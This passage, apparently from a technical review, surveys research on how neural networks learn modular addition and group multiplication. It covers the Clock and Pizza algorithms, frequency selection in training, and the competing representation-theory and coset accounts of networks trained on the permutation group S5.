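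This version fails on opposite points just as the Pizza does. Replacing the absolute value with a square therefore doesn't remove the weakness, which comes from treating both inputs identically.

Gromov showed by experiment, but could not prove, that the same weights work with ReLUs if the layer is wide enough. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves it. With independent random offsets, a ReLU neuron's average contribution to candidate c is 4/(3π²) · cos w(a + b − c), which is the Clock's formula scaled down. The probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for idealised ReLU networks whose weights follow cosine or square waves, and *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a ReLU network with embedding weights that resemble the Pizza's. These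 proofs establish that such weights would solve the task, but not that training finds them.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Zhong and colleagues confirmed, mainly by running a trained layer on every pair of inputs, that it doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues wanted to explain how several hundred neurons do this together. They trained 151 transformers with constant attention, a modulus of 59 and 512 neurons each, and closely studied one that used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

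Nearly every neuron in that network worked mainly with one frequency, and its output offset was almost exactly twice its input offset. Each neuron's input and output weights together therefore double the angle, so a neuron that responds most strongly to midpoints at 210 degrees adds most to the candidate at 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees. A single neuron doubles the angle only crudely, because it responds to half of all directions, but the neurons' offsets are spread around the whole circle.

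If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread offsets φ, their sum would become an integral, the area under a curve, and this integral has an exact value:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c)

with φ running over a full turn. A real network has only a limited number of neurons for each frequency, and each neuron acts as one rectangle under the curve. The curve's value at the neuron's offset gives the rectangle's height, and the size of the neuron's weights gives its width. Adding up the rectangles approximates the area, as in the usual numerical method for computing an integral. The midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, scales all the rectangles equally, so the total matches the Pizza's formula.

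Yip and colleagues checked all inputs and found that the rectangles missed the integral by only 3 to 5 per cent of its average size. They also derived a guarantee that does not require checking every input. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a rectangle of known width can miss the area beneath the curve by only a limited amount. They added up these limits, plus an allowance for offsets that are not exactly doubled, to get the following bounds.

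| Frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

A bound below 100 per cent guarantees that the integral predicts the layer's output better than a prediction of zero would. But the bounds are more than ten times the actual errors, partly because the method does not account for overestimates and underestimates cancelling out. The bounds also do not guarantee that the network picks the right answer.

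The account also fits many, but not all, of the other networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In 78 of those 100, the output offsets were close to twice the input offsets at every important frequency, and in 54 the offsets were roughly evenly spread. Among the 100 networks, the rectangles came within 10 per cent of the integral for 295 of 358 combinations of network and frequency.

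Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock's formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in their main network's complete logits, while the Pizza's explained only 86 per cent. This seems to contradict the Pizza, but splitting the ReLU into x/2 and |x|/2 resolved the contradiction. For the logits from the absolute-value part alone, the Pizza's formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock's 85 per cent. The rest of the difference came from a weaker wave in each neuron's input, usually at twice its main frequency. This wave adds a term of the form −cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c), which is the score of an accompanying pizza. The term increases the right answer's lead for nearly opposite pairs, and so makes the logits depend less on a − b.

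Circle isolation deletes these doubled frequencies, so the 99 per cent fit in Model A applies to each main circle by itself. A network's complete logits can look like the Clock's even when its main circles use the Pizza method. The accompanying waves may also have been stronger in Yip and colleagues' networks, which trained for half as many passes as Model A and with a weight decay of 0.01 instead of 2. If weight decay prunes these waves, as Zhong and colleagues conjecture, more of them should remain under the weaker setting.

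## What decides which solution a network learns?

To find out where the Clock replaces the Pizza, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks intermediate between Model A, which has constant attention, and Model B, which has learned attention. Examining each by hand would have taken too long, so they devised two measures that a program can compute for any network.

### Two measures for sorting networks

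Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two inputs. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding is a list that shows, for each number in the embedding, how fast the logit rises when that number rises. If Q is the logit of candidate c, and E_a and E_b are the embeddings of a and b, the measure is

s = average of sim(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b)

where sim is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Zhong and colleagues took the average over 100 random choices of a, b and c.

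In the Pizza, the logit depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to either one has the same effect and the measure is 1. In the Clock, the position of b determines how a change to a affects the logit, and vice versa. For a single circle, the Clock's formula gives a similarity of cos w(a − b), which averages about 0 over random pairs. Model A scored 99.37 per cent and Model B 33.36 per cent. Model A probably falls just short of 100 because a skip connection carries b's embedding, but not a's, directly past the attention step. Model B's gradients are clearly asymmetric, but its score is well above 0, so the Clock's formula may not fully describe that network.

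Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference, compared with how much it varies among all pairs:

q = (average over d of std[Q(a, a + d)]) / std[Q(a, b)]

Here Q(a, b) is the logit of the right answer and std is the standard deviation, taken in the numerator over all a for a fixed difference d. The measure ranges from 0 to 1. In the Pizza's formula, this logit depends only on the difference, so the measure is 0. Zhong and colleagues report that Pizza networks typically score between 0 and 0.4 and Clock networks between 0.4 and 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

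Low distance irrelevance is stronger evidence for the Pizza than high distance irrelevance is for the Clock. The Clock's formula gives every right answer the same logit, so an ideal Clock has no variation to measure. High distance irrelevance means only that the variation comes from something other than the difference between the inputs, which could be any of many kinds of imperfection. Zhong and colleagues therefore use low distance irrelevance to identify the Pizza and symmetric gradients to rule out the Clock. In their experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had a gradient symmetricity close to 1.

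They also define the Pizza by this pattern in its logits, not by a particular arrangement of neurons. They prove that any weighted sum of the coordinates of a and b that treats a and b alike contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). Many different circuits could therefore count as Pizzas. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed that the two measures separate two algorithms.

### Attention, width and depth

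To move gradually from Model A to Model B, Zhong and colleagues introduced the attention rate, a setting r between 0 and 1. They replaced the matrix M of learned attention weights with

M′ = rM + (1 − r)J

where J is a matrix of ones. Setting r to 0 gives Model A's design, and setting it to 1 gives Model B's. They chose the rate at random for each run, trained one-layer transformers with a width of 128, and kept only those that got every unseen sum right. In further runs they also varied the width from 32 to 512, or used two to four layers.

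Among the one-layer networks with circular embeddings, low attention rates mostly led to Pizzas and high ones to Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary moved to higher attention rates as the networks got wider. Zhong and colleagues explain both findings by the balance between attention and the linear layers. The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can perform, while the Pizza needs only linear layers and ReLUs. Widening a network lengthens the vectors its linear layers produce, but each attention weight is still a single number, so the linear layers benefit more.

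If this explanation is right, a wide enough network should learn the Pizza even with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues tested this and obtained such a network at a width of 1,024 and an attention rate of 1, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. But it took them several tries, so the design allows the Pizza at that width but doesn't guarantee it. The explanation is also hard to test in detail because the width sets the length of the embeddings, the size of each attention head and the number of ReLU neurons all at once.

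The boundary also appeared with small changes in design: a smoother activation function (GeLU), separate embeddings for the first and second number, and an equals sign added to the sequence, as in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

Some networks lie between the two types. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these are hybrids in which some circles work as Clocks and others as Pizzas. A network can also change during training. In one run with ordinary attention, the logits depended on a − b early on, as a Pizza's do, but this dependence gradually faded.

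Other parts of the design matter besides attention. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks without attention that either added the two embeddings or concatenated them. With a single ReLU layer, concatenation gave much higher distance irrelevance and fewer circular embeddings. This may be because concatenation allows independent offsets for a and b, as in Gromov's construction. However, networks that added separate embeddings for the two numbers behaved much like those with a shared embedding, even though they could also treat a and b differently. In transformers with separate embeddings, training often aligned the two sets of circles anyway. The solutions a design allows are therefore a poor guide to which one training finds. Among networks that added the embeddings, those with an extra linear layer were more Pizza-like.

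### Networks without clean circles

The boundary between Pizzas and Clocks describes only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, because they left out every network whose embedding was not circular. Among the successful transformers, 34.31 per cent of those with one layer had circular embeddings, compared with 9.95 per cent of those with two layers, 11.55 per cent with three and 6.08 per cent with four.

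The test measures a score called circularity. It fits the best single wave to each of the embedding's first four principal components, calculates the share of the component's squared size that the wave accounts for, and averages the four shares. A network had to score at least 99.5 per cent to count as circular. Models A and B both scored around 99.8 per cent.

Some of the excluded networks arranged the numbers along a line, and others along a looping curve in three dimensions. These arrangements were more common in deeper networks and also appeared at low attention rates. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms behind them for later study. Most of their successful networks fell into neither the Clock nor the Pizza category, so this work does not show that transformers learn one or the other.

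However, a network with circles can still fail the test. If two circles are about equally strong, principal component analysis can return directions that mix them, which lowers the score. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that, on one embedding, a Fourier transform showed the circles more clearly than principal components did. Some of the excluded networks may therefore use the same waves as the others, but the published shares do not show how many.

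### Why some networks use every frequency

Networks of the same type can still differ in which frequencies they use and how many. Nanda and colleagues' main transformer used five of the 56 frequencies its modulus allowed, while He and colleagues' networks used all 11 that theirs allowed. An important difference is that the transformer learned its embedding, whereas He and colleagues mainly studied networks given one-hot vectors.

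Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explain why a network with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer should use every frequency. Their argument is based on the margin, which for one sum is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit. The network's margin is the smallest of these differences over all sums. Doubling all the weights increases the margin without changing any answer, so a fair comparison must hold the overall size of the weights fixed. Wei and colleagues had already proved that as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the margin of the best solution to the training objective approaches the largest possible for weights of that overall size.

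The task is then to find the network with the largest margin. Morwani and colleagues first replace the highest wrong logit in the margin with the average of the wrong logits. This averaged margin is a sum of separate contributions from each neuron, so they can work out which kind of neuron contributes most for the size of its weights. The neurons that contribute most have incoming and outgoing weights that all follow waves of a single frequency. The averaged margin is never smaller than the true margin, and the two are equal when all the wrong answers have the same logit. The last step is therefore to combine single-frequency neurons so that the wrong logits are all equal.

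The wrong answers all tie only if the network uses every frequency with equal strength. With a modulus of 113, adding the scores cos w(a + b − c) over all 56 frequencies gives the right answer a score of 56 and every wrong answer exactly −0.5. The right answer therefore leads by 56.5, or 101 per cent of the top score. With Nanda and colleagues' five frequencies, the lead was only 48 per cent.

The theorem covers networks that square their neurons' inputs and have at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or eight per frequency. In every network with the largest margin, each neuron has one frequency, and each frequency has at least one neuron. Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that gets every sum right with weights that are not concentrated on a few frequencies, but its margin is smaller. When they trained networks with a modulus of 71, the margin approached the predicted maximum.

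The theorem depends on measuring the size of the weights by adding up the cubes of the neurons' weight lengths. Doubling the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies both its output and this penalty by eight, so many small neurons can produce the same output as a few large ones with the same total penalty. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares instead, which gives a few large neurons the lower penalty. He et al. describe the cubic penalty as non-standard. Morwani et al. did find single-frequency neurons in a ReLU network with the ordinary penalty, but their proof does not cover that case.

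### A race inside each neuron

The margin argument identifies the best solution but doesn't explain how training reaches it. He and colleagues studied that process directly. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and by the end of training one frequency dominates. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the starting weights largely determine which frequency dominates.

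For one frequency in one neuron, let u be the strength of its wave in the incoming weights and v its strength in the outgoing weights. Let D be the misalignment, which is twice the incoming wave's offset minus the outgoing wave's offset. With small starting weights and squaring neurons, He and colleagues derive these approximate rates of change early in training:

du/dt ≈ 2p · u · v · cos D

dv/dt ≈ p · u² · cos D

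Both rates increase as the waves get stronger, so growth accelerates. Both also contain cos D, so a frequency grows fastest when its offsets already match. A frequency that starts out strong and well aligned therefore gains a small early advantage, and accelerating growth makes it dominant. A third equation shows that D moves towards zero, which explains why the output offset is twice the input offset, a rule Yip and colleagues had also observed.

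In this approximation, the frequencies in a neuron grow independently, each at its own speed, and the competition in one neuron does not affect the others. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, each frequency wins in about 47 neurons on average, and it is extremely unlikely that any frequency wins in none. Training on one-hot inputs can therefore produce the full set of frequencies required by Morwani and colleagues' theorem without any coordination between the neurons.

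He and colleagues then worked out how these neurons produce an answer together. Their network applies the same weights to both inputs, so each neuron's useful signal carries the squared factor that weakens the logits for opposite points. That signal can be rewritten as three waves:

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos w(a + b − c) = ½ cos w(a + b − c) + ¼ cos w(2a − c) + ¼ cos w(2b − c)

Adding up the neurons cancels the other terms, which depend on each neuron's offset. Adding up all the frequencies then leaves a peak at the right answer and two smaller peaks at 2a and 2b. For 8 + 6 modulo 23, the right answer, 14, scores 10.5 on a suitable scale, while 16 (twice 8) and 12 (twice 6) score 4.75 and all other candidates score −1. The weakness at opposite points has become these two false peaks. They don't cause errors, because the right answer always has a clear lead, which training can enlarge by scaling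 up the weights.

He and colleagues also compared this arrangement with ones that used fewer frequencies or unevenly spread offsets. For the same number of neurons, the full set of frequencies with evenly spread offsets gave the largest lead.

### Why learned embeddings keep only a few circles

When a network learns its embedding, all its neurons receive the same list of numbers for each input. If weight decay removes a frequency from the embedding, every neuron loses it. Frequencies therefore compete across the whole network instead of within each neuron, which may be why so few survive.

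Ding and colleagues studied this competition in networks that concatenated two learned embeddings and passed them through two layers of 100 neurons. A modulus of 59 allows 29 circles. All of them were present at the start, because a random embedding contains some of every frequency, but typically only three to five remained after training.

In these experiments, two properties at the start of training made a circle more likely to survive. One was its strength in the initial embedding. Across 10 embeddings, with 50 training runs each, the correlation between initial strength and survival rate was 0.85. The other was how much it shrank during the first few training steps. Weight decay shrank all the circles at first, and those that shrank least tended to survive. A simple classifier using both properties separated surviving circles from the rest with 83.8 per cent accuracy.

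To test whether initial strength affects which frequencies survive, rather than only correlating with survival, Ding and colleagues changed it directly. When they made one frequency much stronger than the others before training, it survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. They also tried leaving two frequencies strong and reducing all the others almost to zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but training sometimes revived one of the nearly absent frequencies instead of keeping the second strong one. Initial strength therefore affects the outcome but doesn't fully determine it.

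The number of surviving circles increased with the modulus and with the length of the embedding, which ranged from 16 to 128 numbers. Ding and colleagues compare embedding length to the resources of an ecosystem, where more resources support more species. Their networks could not do the task with one circle, still had considerable loss with two, and had close to zero loss with three. Equations fitted to the circles' strengths over time suggested that some pairs of circles help each other grow while others compete, unlike the independent races in He and colleagues' approximation. McCracken and colleagues later argued that the number of frequencies needed by networks with learned embeddings grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

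### The same waves in more or fewer neurons

The experiments so far varied the network's design or its starting weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) varies the learning rule, which includes both the method for calculating how each weight should change and the optimizer that turns the result into an update. The networks learned addition modulo 31 from one-hot inputs and had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The standard rule was backpropagation, the usual way of calculating gradients, with the Adam optimizer. The alternatives included eight other optimizers and deep feedback control, which calculates the weight changes by steering the network's output towards a target.

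The choice of rule determined whether the network generalised. With four of the rules, networks fitted the training pairs but stayed near zero accuracy on unseen ones for 15,000 passes. The networks that generalised all passed the same tests for a computation based on waves in a + b. Their distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, far above the Pizza's range. Adding the Pizza's formula to the fit explained at most 0.12 per cent more of the variance in their logits, compared with 19 per cent for artificial Pizza logits.

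This is strong evidence against the Pizza, but weaker evidence that the networks all compute in the same way. The waves in a + b explained only 42 to 90 per cent of the variance in the logits, depending on the learning rule (57 per cent for the standard rule), compared with 95 per cent in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. The unexplained variance had little in common between runs, which suggests noise more than a second shared method. For two of the rules, the fitted waves alone also gave the right answer for every unseen pair. But the networks received concatenated inputs, and Zhong and colleagues had already found very high distance irrelevance in a concatenating design. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the learning rule could affect whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza in a design where both are common.

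The rules did change how many neurons shared the work. The paper estimates this from the lengths aⱼ of the neurons' outgoing weights:

effective number = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

The effective number of neurons is 256 if all 256 neurons have equally large outgoing weights, and 1 if only one neuron has any. The standard rule produced about 154 effective neurons in the first layer and left about 84 neurons almost unused. Seven of the other optimizers produced between 120 and 157 effective neurons. Deep feedback control produced about 235, and a version of the standard rule that gave every neuron a gradient of the same size produced 254.

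The difference comes from weight decay. In these runs, the standard rule adds the decay to each neuron's gradient, and Adam then rescales the total. A neuron with a small gradient still gets a full-sized update, but the update mostly shrinks its weights, so the neuron contributes less and less. Equalizing the gradients prevents this. Two further experiments support the explanation. Adjusting only each neuron's decay spread the computation just as widely, while adjusting the decay and gradient together, which keeps their ratio the same, left it as concentrated as before.

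The table compares the standard network with the one trained on equal gradients. Its last two rows show how many passes each network needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy on a new task.

| Test | Standard (154 effective neurons) | Equal gradients (254) | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons deleted, most damaging first, before accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 | – |
| Share of neurons deleted, smallest first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% | – |
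| Passes to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Passes to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

Spreading the work made the network more resistant to damage but lowered its accuracy on unseen sums by about two percentage points. The standard network also learned subtraction more than twice as fast as the other one. Subtraction needs the same waves in new combinations, and the standard network's almost unused neurons could form them. Without these neurons, it took 1,204 passes instead of 652. Multiplication arranges the numbers differently, and neither network did as well on it as one trained from scratch. Two networks can pass the same tests for an algorithm and still respond very differently to damage or further training.

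### Diffusion models and kernel machines

Waves of this kind also appear in systems quite unlike the networks above. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. It received pictures of two letters that stood for numbers modulo 23 and had to draw the letter for their sum. With one fixed picture for each number, the model used four frequencies (1, 3, 7 and 9). For frequency 1, one combination of its internal values came to about

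138,910 cos wa · cos wb − 139,849 sin wa · sin wb

The two coefficients nearly match, as the identity for cos w(a + b) requires. These products appear after the attention step but before the next layer's activation function, so attention must have computed them. This model is therefore a clearer case of multiplication by attention than Nanda and colleagues' transformer, where only two of the four heads worked this way.

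In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used a kernel machine, with no neurons or gradient descent. A kernel machine predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. The measure of similarity is ordinarily fixed, but theirs fits the training pairs, works out which combinations of input entries most affect its predictions, gives those more weight in the measure, and repeats. The machine fitted the training pairs perfectly at every round, but with a modulus of 61 its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds before rising sharply to 100 per cent.

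By then, the weights linking the entries for a to the entries for b had formed a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. Any such matrix is a combination of the waves that the neural networks learn. Mallinar and colleagues found that an ordinary kernel machine learns modular addition easily if its inputs first pass through random circulant matrices. They also argue theoretically that kernel machines with these features carry out Nanda and colleagues' Fourier multiplication algorithm, the Clock. So neither grokking nor the use of waves requires neurons or gradient descent.

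## What do networks learn for groups other than modular addition?

The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form the permutation group S5. Combining two shuffles is a task like modular addition. The network receives shuffles a and b and has to pick the shuffle ab. Order matters, and by the usual convention ab means b followed by a. Chughtai and colleagues used this task to find out whether the Clock is specific to modular addition or one case of a more general method.

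### Shuffles as matrices

A representation gives every member g of a group a square matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying the matrices does the same as combining the members:

ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b)

With three cards, for example, we can place the positions at the corners of an equilateral triangle, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Each of the six shuffles then matches a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix describes. The table gives four of them.

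| Shuffle | Movement of the triangle | First row | Second row | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cards alone | None | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| Swap places 2 and 3 | Reflection | 1, 0 | 0, −1 | 0 |
| Move every card on by one place | Third of a turn | −0.5, −0.87 | 0.87, −0.5 | −1 |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | Reflection | −0.5, 0.87 | 0.87, 0.5 | 0 |

The third matrix times the second equals the fourth, just as swapping the cards in places 2 and 3 and then moving every card on by one has the same result as swapping the cards in places 1 and 2. Multiplying the two matrices in the opposite order gives the matrix for swapping places 1 and 3.

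The trace is the sum of the two numbers on the matrix's diagonal, from top left to bottom right. Mathematicians call the trace of ρ(g) the character of g.

The triangle's representation is irreducible, meaning no choice of axes splits all its matrices into smaller independent blocks. We can also write each shuffle as a 3×3 matrix of zeros and ones that rearranges a list of three numbers, but that representation splits into two blocks. One is a 1×1 matrix that always equals 1 (the trivial representation), because rearranging a list never changes its average. The other is the triangle's 2×2 matrix.

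With five cards, the same split leaves 4×4 matrices, which form the standard representation of S5. The sign representation is even simpler. It assigns 1 to a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. S5 has seven irreducible representations, with matrices of sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6.

### The Clock as a special case

For modular addition, the irreducible representations are mostly rotations of the plane. The matrix ρ(a) has the rows (cos wa, −sin wa) and (sin wa, cos wa), with w = 2πk/p as before, and each frequency k gives a different representation. The only others are the trivial one and, for an even modulus, one that assigns 1 to even numbers and −1 to odd ones. Multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b) gives a matrix whose first column contains cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), calculated as in the Clock's two identities.

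Chughtai and colleagues propose the same procedure for every finite group. The network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by a trace:

score(c) = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

Here c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. A rotation by an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ, so for modular addition the score is 2 cos w(a + b − c), twice the Clock's. The last layer can store ρ(c⁻¹) in its weights, because the trace is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab).

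The right answer gets the highest score because if c = ab, then abc⁻¹ is the identity, whose matrix has ones on the diagonal and a trace equal to its size, d. No other matrix in the representation has a larger trace. Multiplying any member of a finite group by itself enough times gives the identity, so some power of the member's matrix is the identity matrix. The matrix's eigenvalues, the d numbers by which it multiplies vectors in certain directions, are therefore complex numbers of absolute value 1. The trace is their sum, so it equals d only if they all equal 1, in which case the matrix is the identity matrix. Only the right answer gets the highest score if the representation is faithful, meaning that it gives different members different matrices. The standard representation of S5 is faithful, but the sign representation isn't.

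In the standard representation, the score is the number of cards that c and ab put in the same place, minus 1.

| How c differs from the right answer | Candidates | Cards in the right place | Standard score | Sign score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| One swap | 10 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Three cards rotate | 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two swaps | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four cards rotate | 30 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
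| Three rotate, two swap | 20 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Five cards rotate | 24 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

With the standard representation alone, the right answer leads by 50 per cent of the top score, compared with 0.15 per cent for a single circle with a modulus of 113. The sign representation can't identify an answer by itself, but it lowers the scores of the ten closest competitors. Adding the two scores with equal weight raises the lead from 2 to 3.

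### Four lines of evidence

Chughtai and colleagues studied one network in detail. It had separate embeddings for a and b, a single layer of 128 ReLU neurons and no attention. They trained it on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs, and its final loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 4.79 for guessing.

The first evidence came from the logits. The characters of the standard and sign representations explained 84.8 per cent of their variance, and the other representations contributed nothing. Using only these two characters as logits cut the loss by 70 per cent.

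The second line of evidence came from the embeddings, where the standard representation accounted for 93 per cent of the variance and the sign representation for the other 7 per cent. The same two representations accounted for 94 per cent of the output weights. An embedding of 120 group members could vary in 120 independent directions, but this one used only 17: 16 for the entries of a 4×4 matrix and one for the sign.

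Third, the neurons divided by representation, with 119 used for the standard representation, seven for the sign representation, and two that never produced any output. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the 4×4 matrices of ρ(ab) almost exactly from the neurons' outputs. But ρ(ab) accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance in the standard-representation neurons, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) accounted for 77 per cent.

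The last line of evidence came from deleting parts of the neurons' outputs (ablation). Deleting ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss to 7.55, and deleting it for the sign representation raised the loss to 0.0009. Deleting ρ(a), ρ(b) and the unexplained remainder made no difference.

These results are good evidence that the network's answers depend on ρ(ab), but they leave open how the neurons compute it. Chughtai and colleagues worked out this step in full only for the sign representation. If s and t are the signs of a and b, four neurons are enough to multiply them:

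ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

They expected larger matrices to work in a similar way but did not show it.

### The same family, different members

Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks with and without attention on seven groups, four times each. The groups included S5, S6, addition modulo 113 and 118, and the symmetries of regular polygons. In the networks without attention, the representations each network learned explained at least 99 per cent of the variance in its embeddings. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality, since one algorithm described every network.

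The evidence was less clear for modular addition. Keeping only the ρ(ab) terms in the neurons lowered the average loss for S5, but raised it from 0.000016 to 0.007 for addition modulo 113. That is still tiny compared with the loss from guessing, but the increase means other terms were helping these networks.

Chughtai and colleagues found evidence against strong universality: the type and number of representations varied across 50 training runs on S5. Most networks used two, typically sign and standard, but some used more, and none used the one with 6×6 matrices. Representations with smaller matrices did not always come first. Networks also learned the standard representation more often than standard times sign, which also has 4×4 matrices and gives better performance for the same total size of weights. Their detailed study of one network had revealed only two of the six useful representations,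 so they recommend checking many networks before generalising from one. They still hoped that researchers could draw up a "periodic table" of the features that networks can learn.

### Detecting cosets instead

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same design but reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6 and looked at each neuron's value before the ReLU. Most neurons took only a handful of distinct values, and shuffles in the same coset of some subgroup got the same value.

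Their account is easiest to follow with three cards and a neuron that detects whether the combined shuffle ab moves the card in place 1 to place 3. Shuffle b comes first and moves that card to some place. Shuffle a then moves the card from one of the places to place 3. If these two places are the same, the card that started in place 1 ends up in place 3.

The neuron compares the places by using a number for each: 2 for place 1, 0 for place 2 and −2 for place 3. It adds the number for the place from which a fills place 3 and subtracts the number for the place to which b sends the card. The table shows the total for each of the nine cases.

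| | a fills place 3 from place 1 | from place 2 | from place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b sends the card to place 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| b sends the card to place 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| b sends the card to place 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The total is zero exactly when the card ends up in place 3. The shuffles b in any one row form a coset of the subgroup that leaves place 1 alone, and the shuffles a in any one column form a coset of the subgroup that leaves place 3 alone. The total can therefore be computed from the coset of each input. The ReLU turns negative totals into zeros, so an output of zero leaves open whether the card reached place 3, but a positive output means it did not. When the output is positive, the last layer can lower the scores of all answers that move the card to place 3. Neurons for the other cards and places rule out further answers until only one remains.

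Five cards give 25 combinations of card and place, and Stander and colleagues illustrate one with the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. They also found neurons that used other subgroups of S5, such as one with 20 members. Both accounts describe much the same circuit for the sign, because the even and odd shuffles are the two cosets of a subgroup.

To match each neuron to a subgroup, they searched all 156 subgroups of S5 for the one that gave the lowest ratio of the neuron's variance within cosets to its total variance. This ratio was below 1 for more than 99.2 per cent of the neurons in their networks, and below one in a million for most of those. Removing the neurons that did not fit any subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and the other two were still 98 and 99 per cent accurate.

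### The case against the matrix account

Stander and colleagues argue that cosets can explain most of the earlier evidence. In the standard representation, the trace counts the cards that two shuffles put in the same place, and each such card corresponds to a coset containing both shuffles. A network that only counts shared cosets would therefore produce logits that follow the characters. Except for the sign representation, they found no evidence of matrices in the embeddings or of neurons multiplying them.

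They also point to findings that the matrix account doesn't predict, most obviously that neurons take constant values on cosets. Subgroups and representations also don't match one to one. Neurons for the symmetries of a pentagon, a subgroup with ten members, used different representations in different runs. Under the matrix account, these would be different circuits even though they behaved identically.

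Stander and colleagues then altered their trained networks to test the coset account. If neurons rely on two values cancelling to zero, reversing the signs of both inputs should not hurt performance, but reversing only one should severely damage it. Noise that tends to push totals up should do more damage than noise that pushes them down, because it makes neurons activate when they should output zero. The absolute value should work better than ReLU, because it separates zero from all other values. All these predictions were correct, and switching to the absolute value cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues regarded this drop as evidence against the matrix account.

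These tests distinguish poorly between the accounts. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated them on networks that add modulo 53. A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so these networks cannot be using the coset method as Stander and colleagues describe it. Even so, the results went in the same direction as the original ones in every test. Both columns are averages over 128 runs.

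| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the first input only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

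The absolute-value test is a particularly weak argument against matrix multiplication, because Chughtai and colleagues' formula for multiplying two signs is already a difference of absolute values, |s + t| − |s − t|. The constant values on cosets are much stronger evidence against it, because the matrix account as originally stated does not explain them.

### How both descriptions can be right

Wu and colleagues looked for structure that both earlier teams had missed. They found that the networks had learned small sets of vectors, which they call ρ-sets, that the representation's matrices permute among themselves. For three cards, the triangle's corners are one such set, because every rotation or reflection in the representation moves corners to corners. For the standard representation of S5, the ρ-set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

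Each neuron uses two of these corners, u and v, and a direction d that it shares with the other neurons in its circuit. Up to scaling, it receives uᵀρ(a)d from a and −dᵀρ(b)v from b, and its output weight for candidate c is −uᵀρ(c)v. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so each expression is a single number.

The three-card neuron above has this form. Its values 2, 0 and −2 are the positions of the triangle's corners along one direction. The value it receives from a is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(a), as Chughtai and colleagues found. This value also depends only on which corner a moves to u, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that a single set of input weights has both properties exactly when it has this form.

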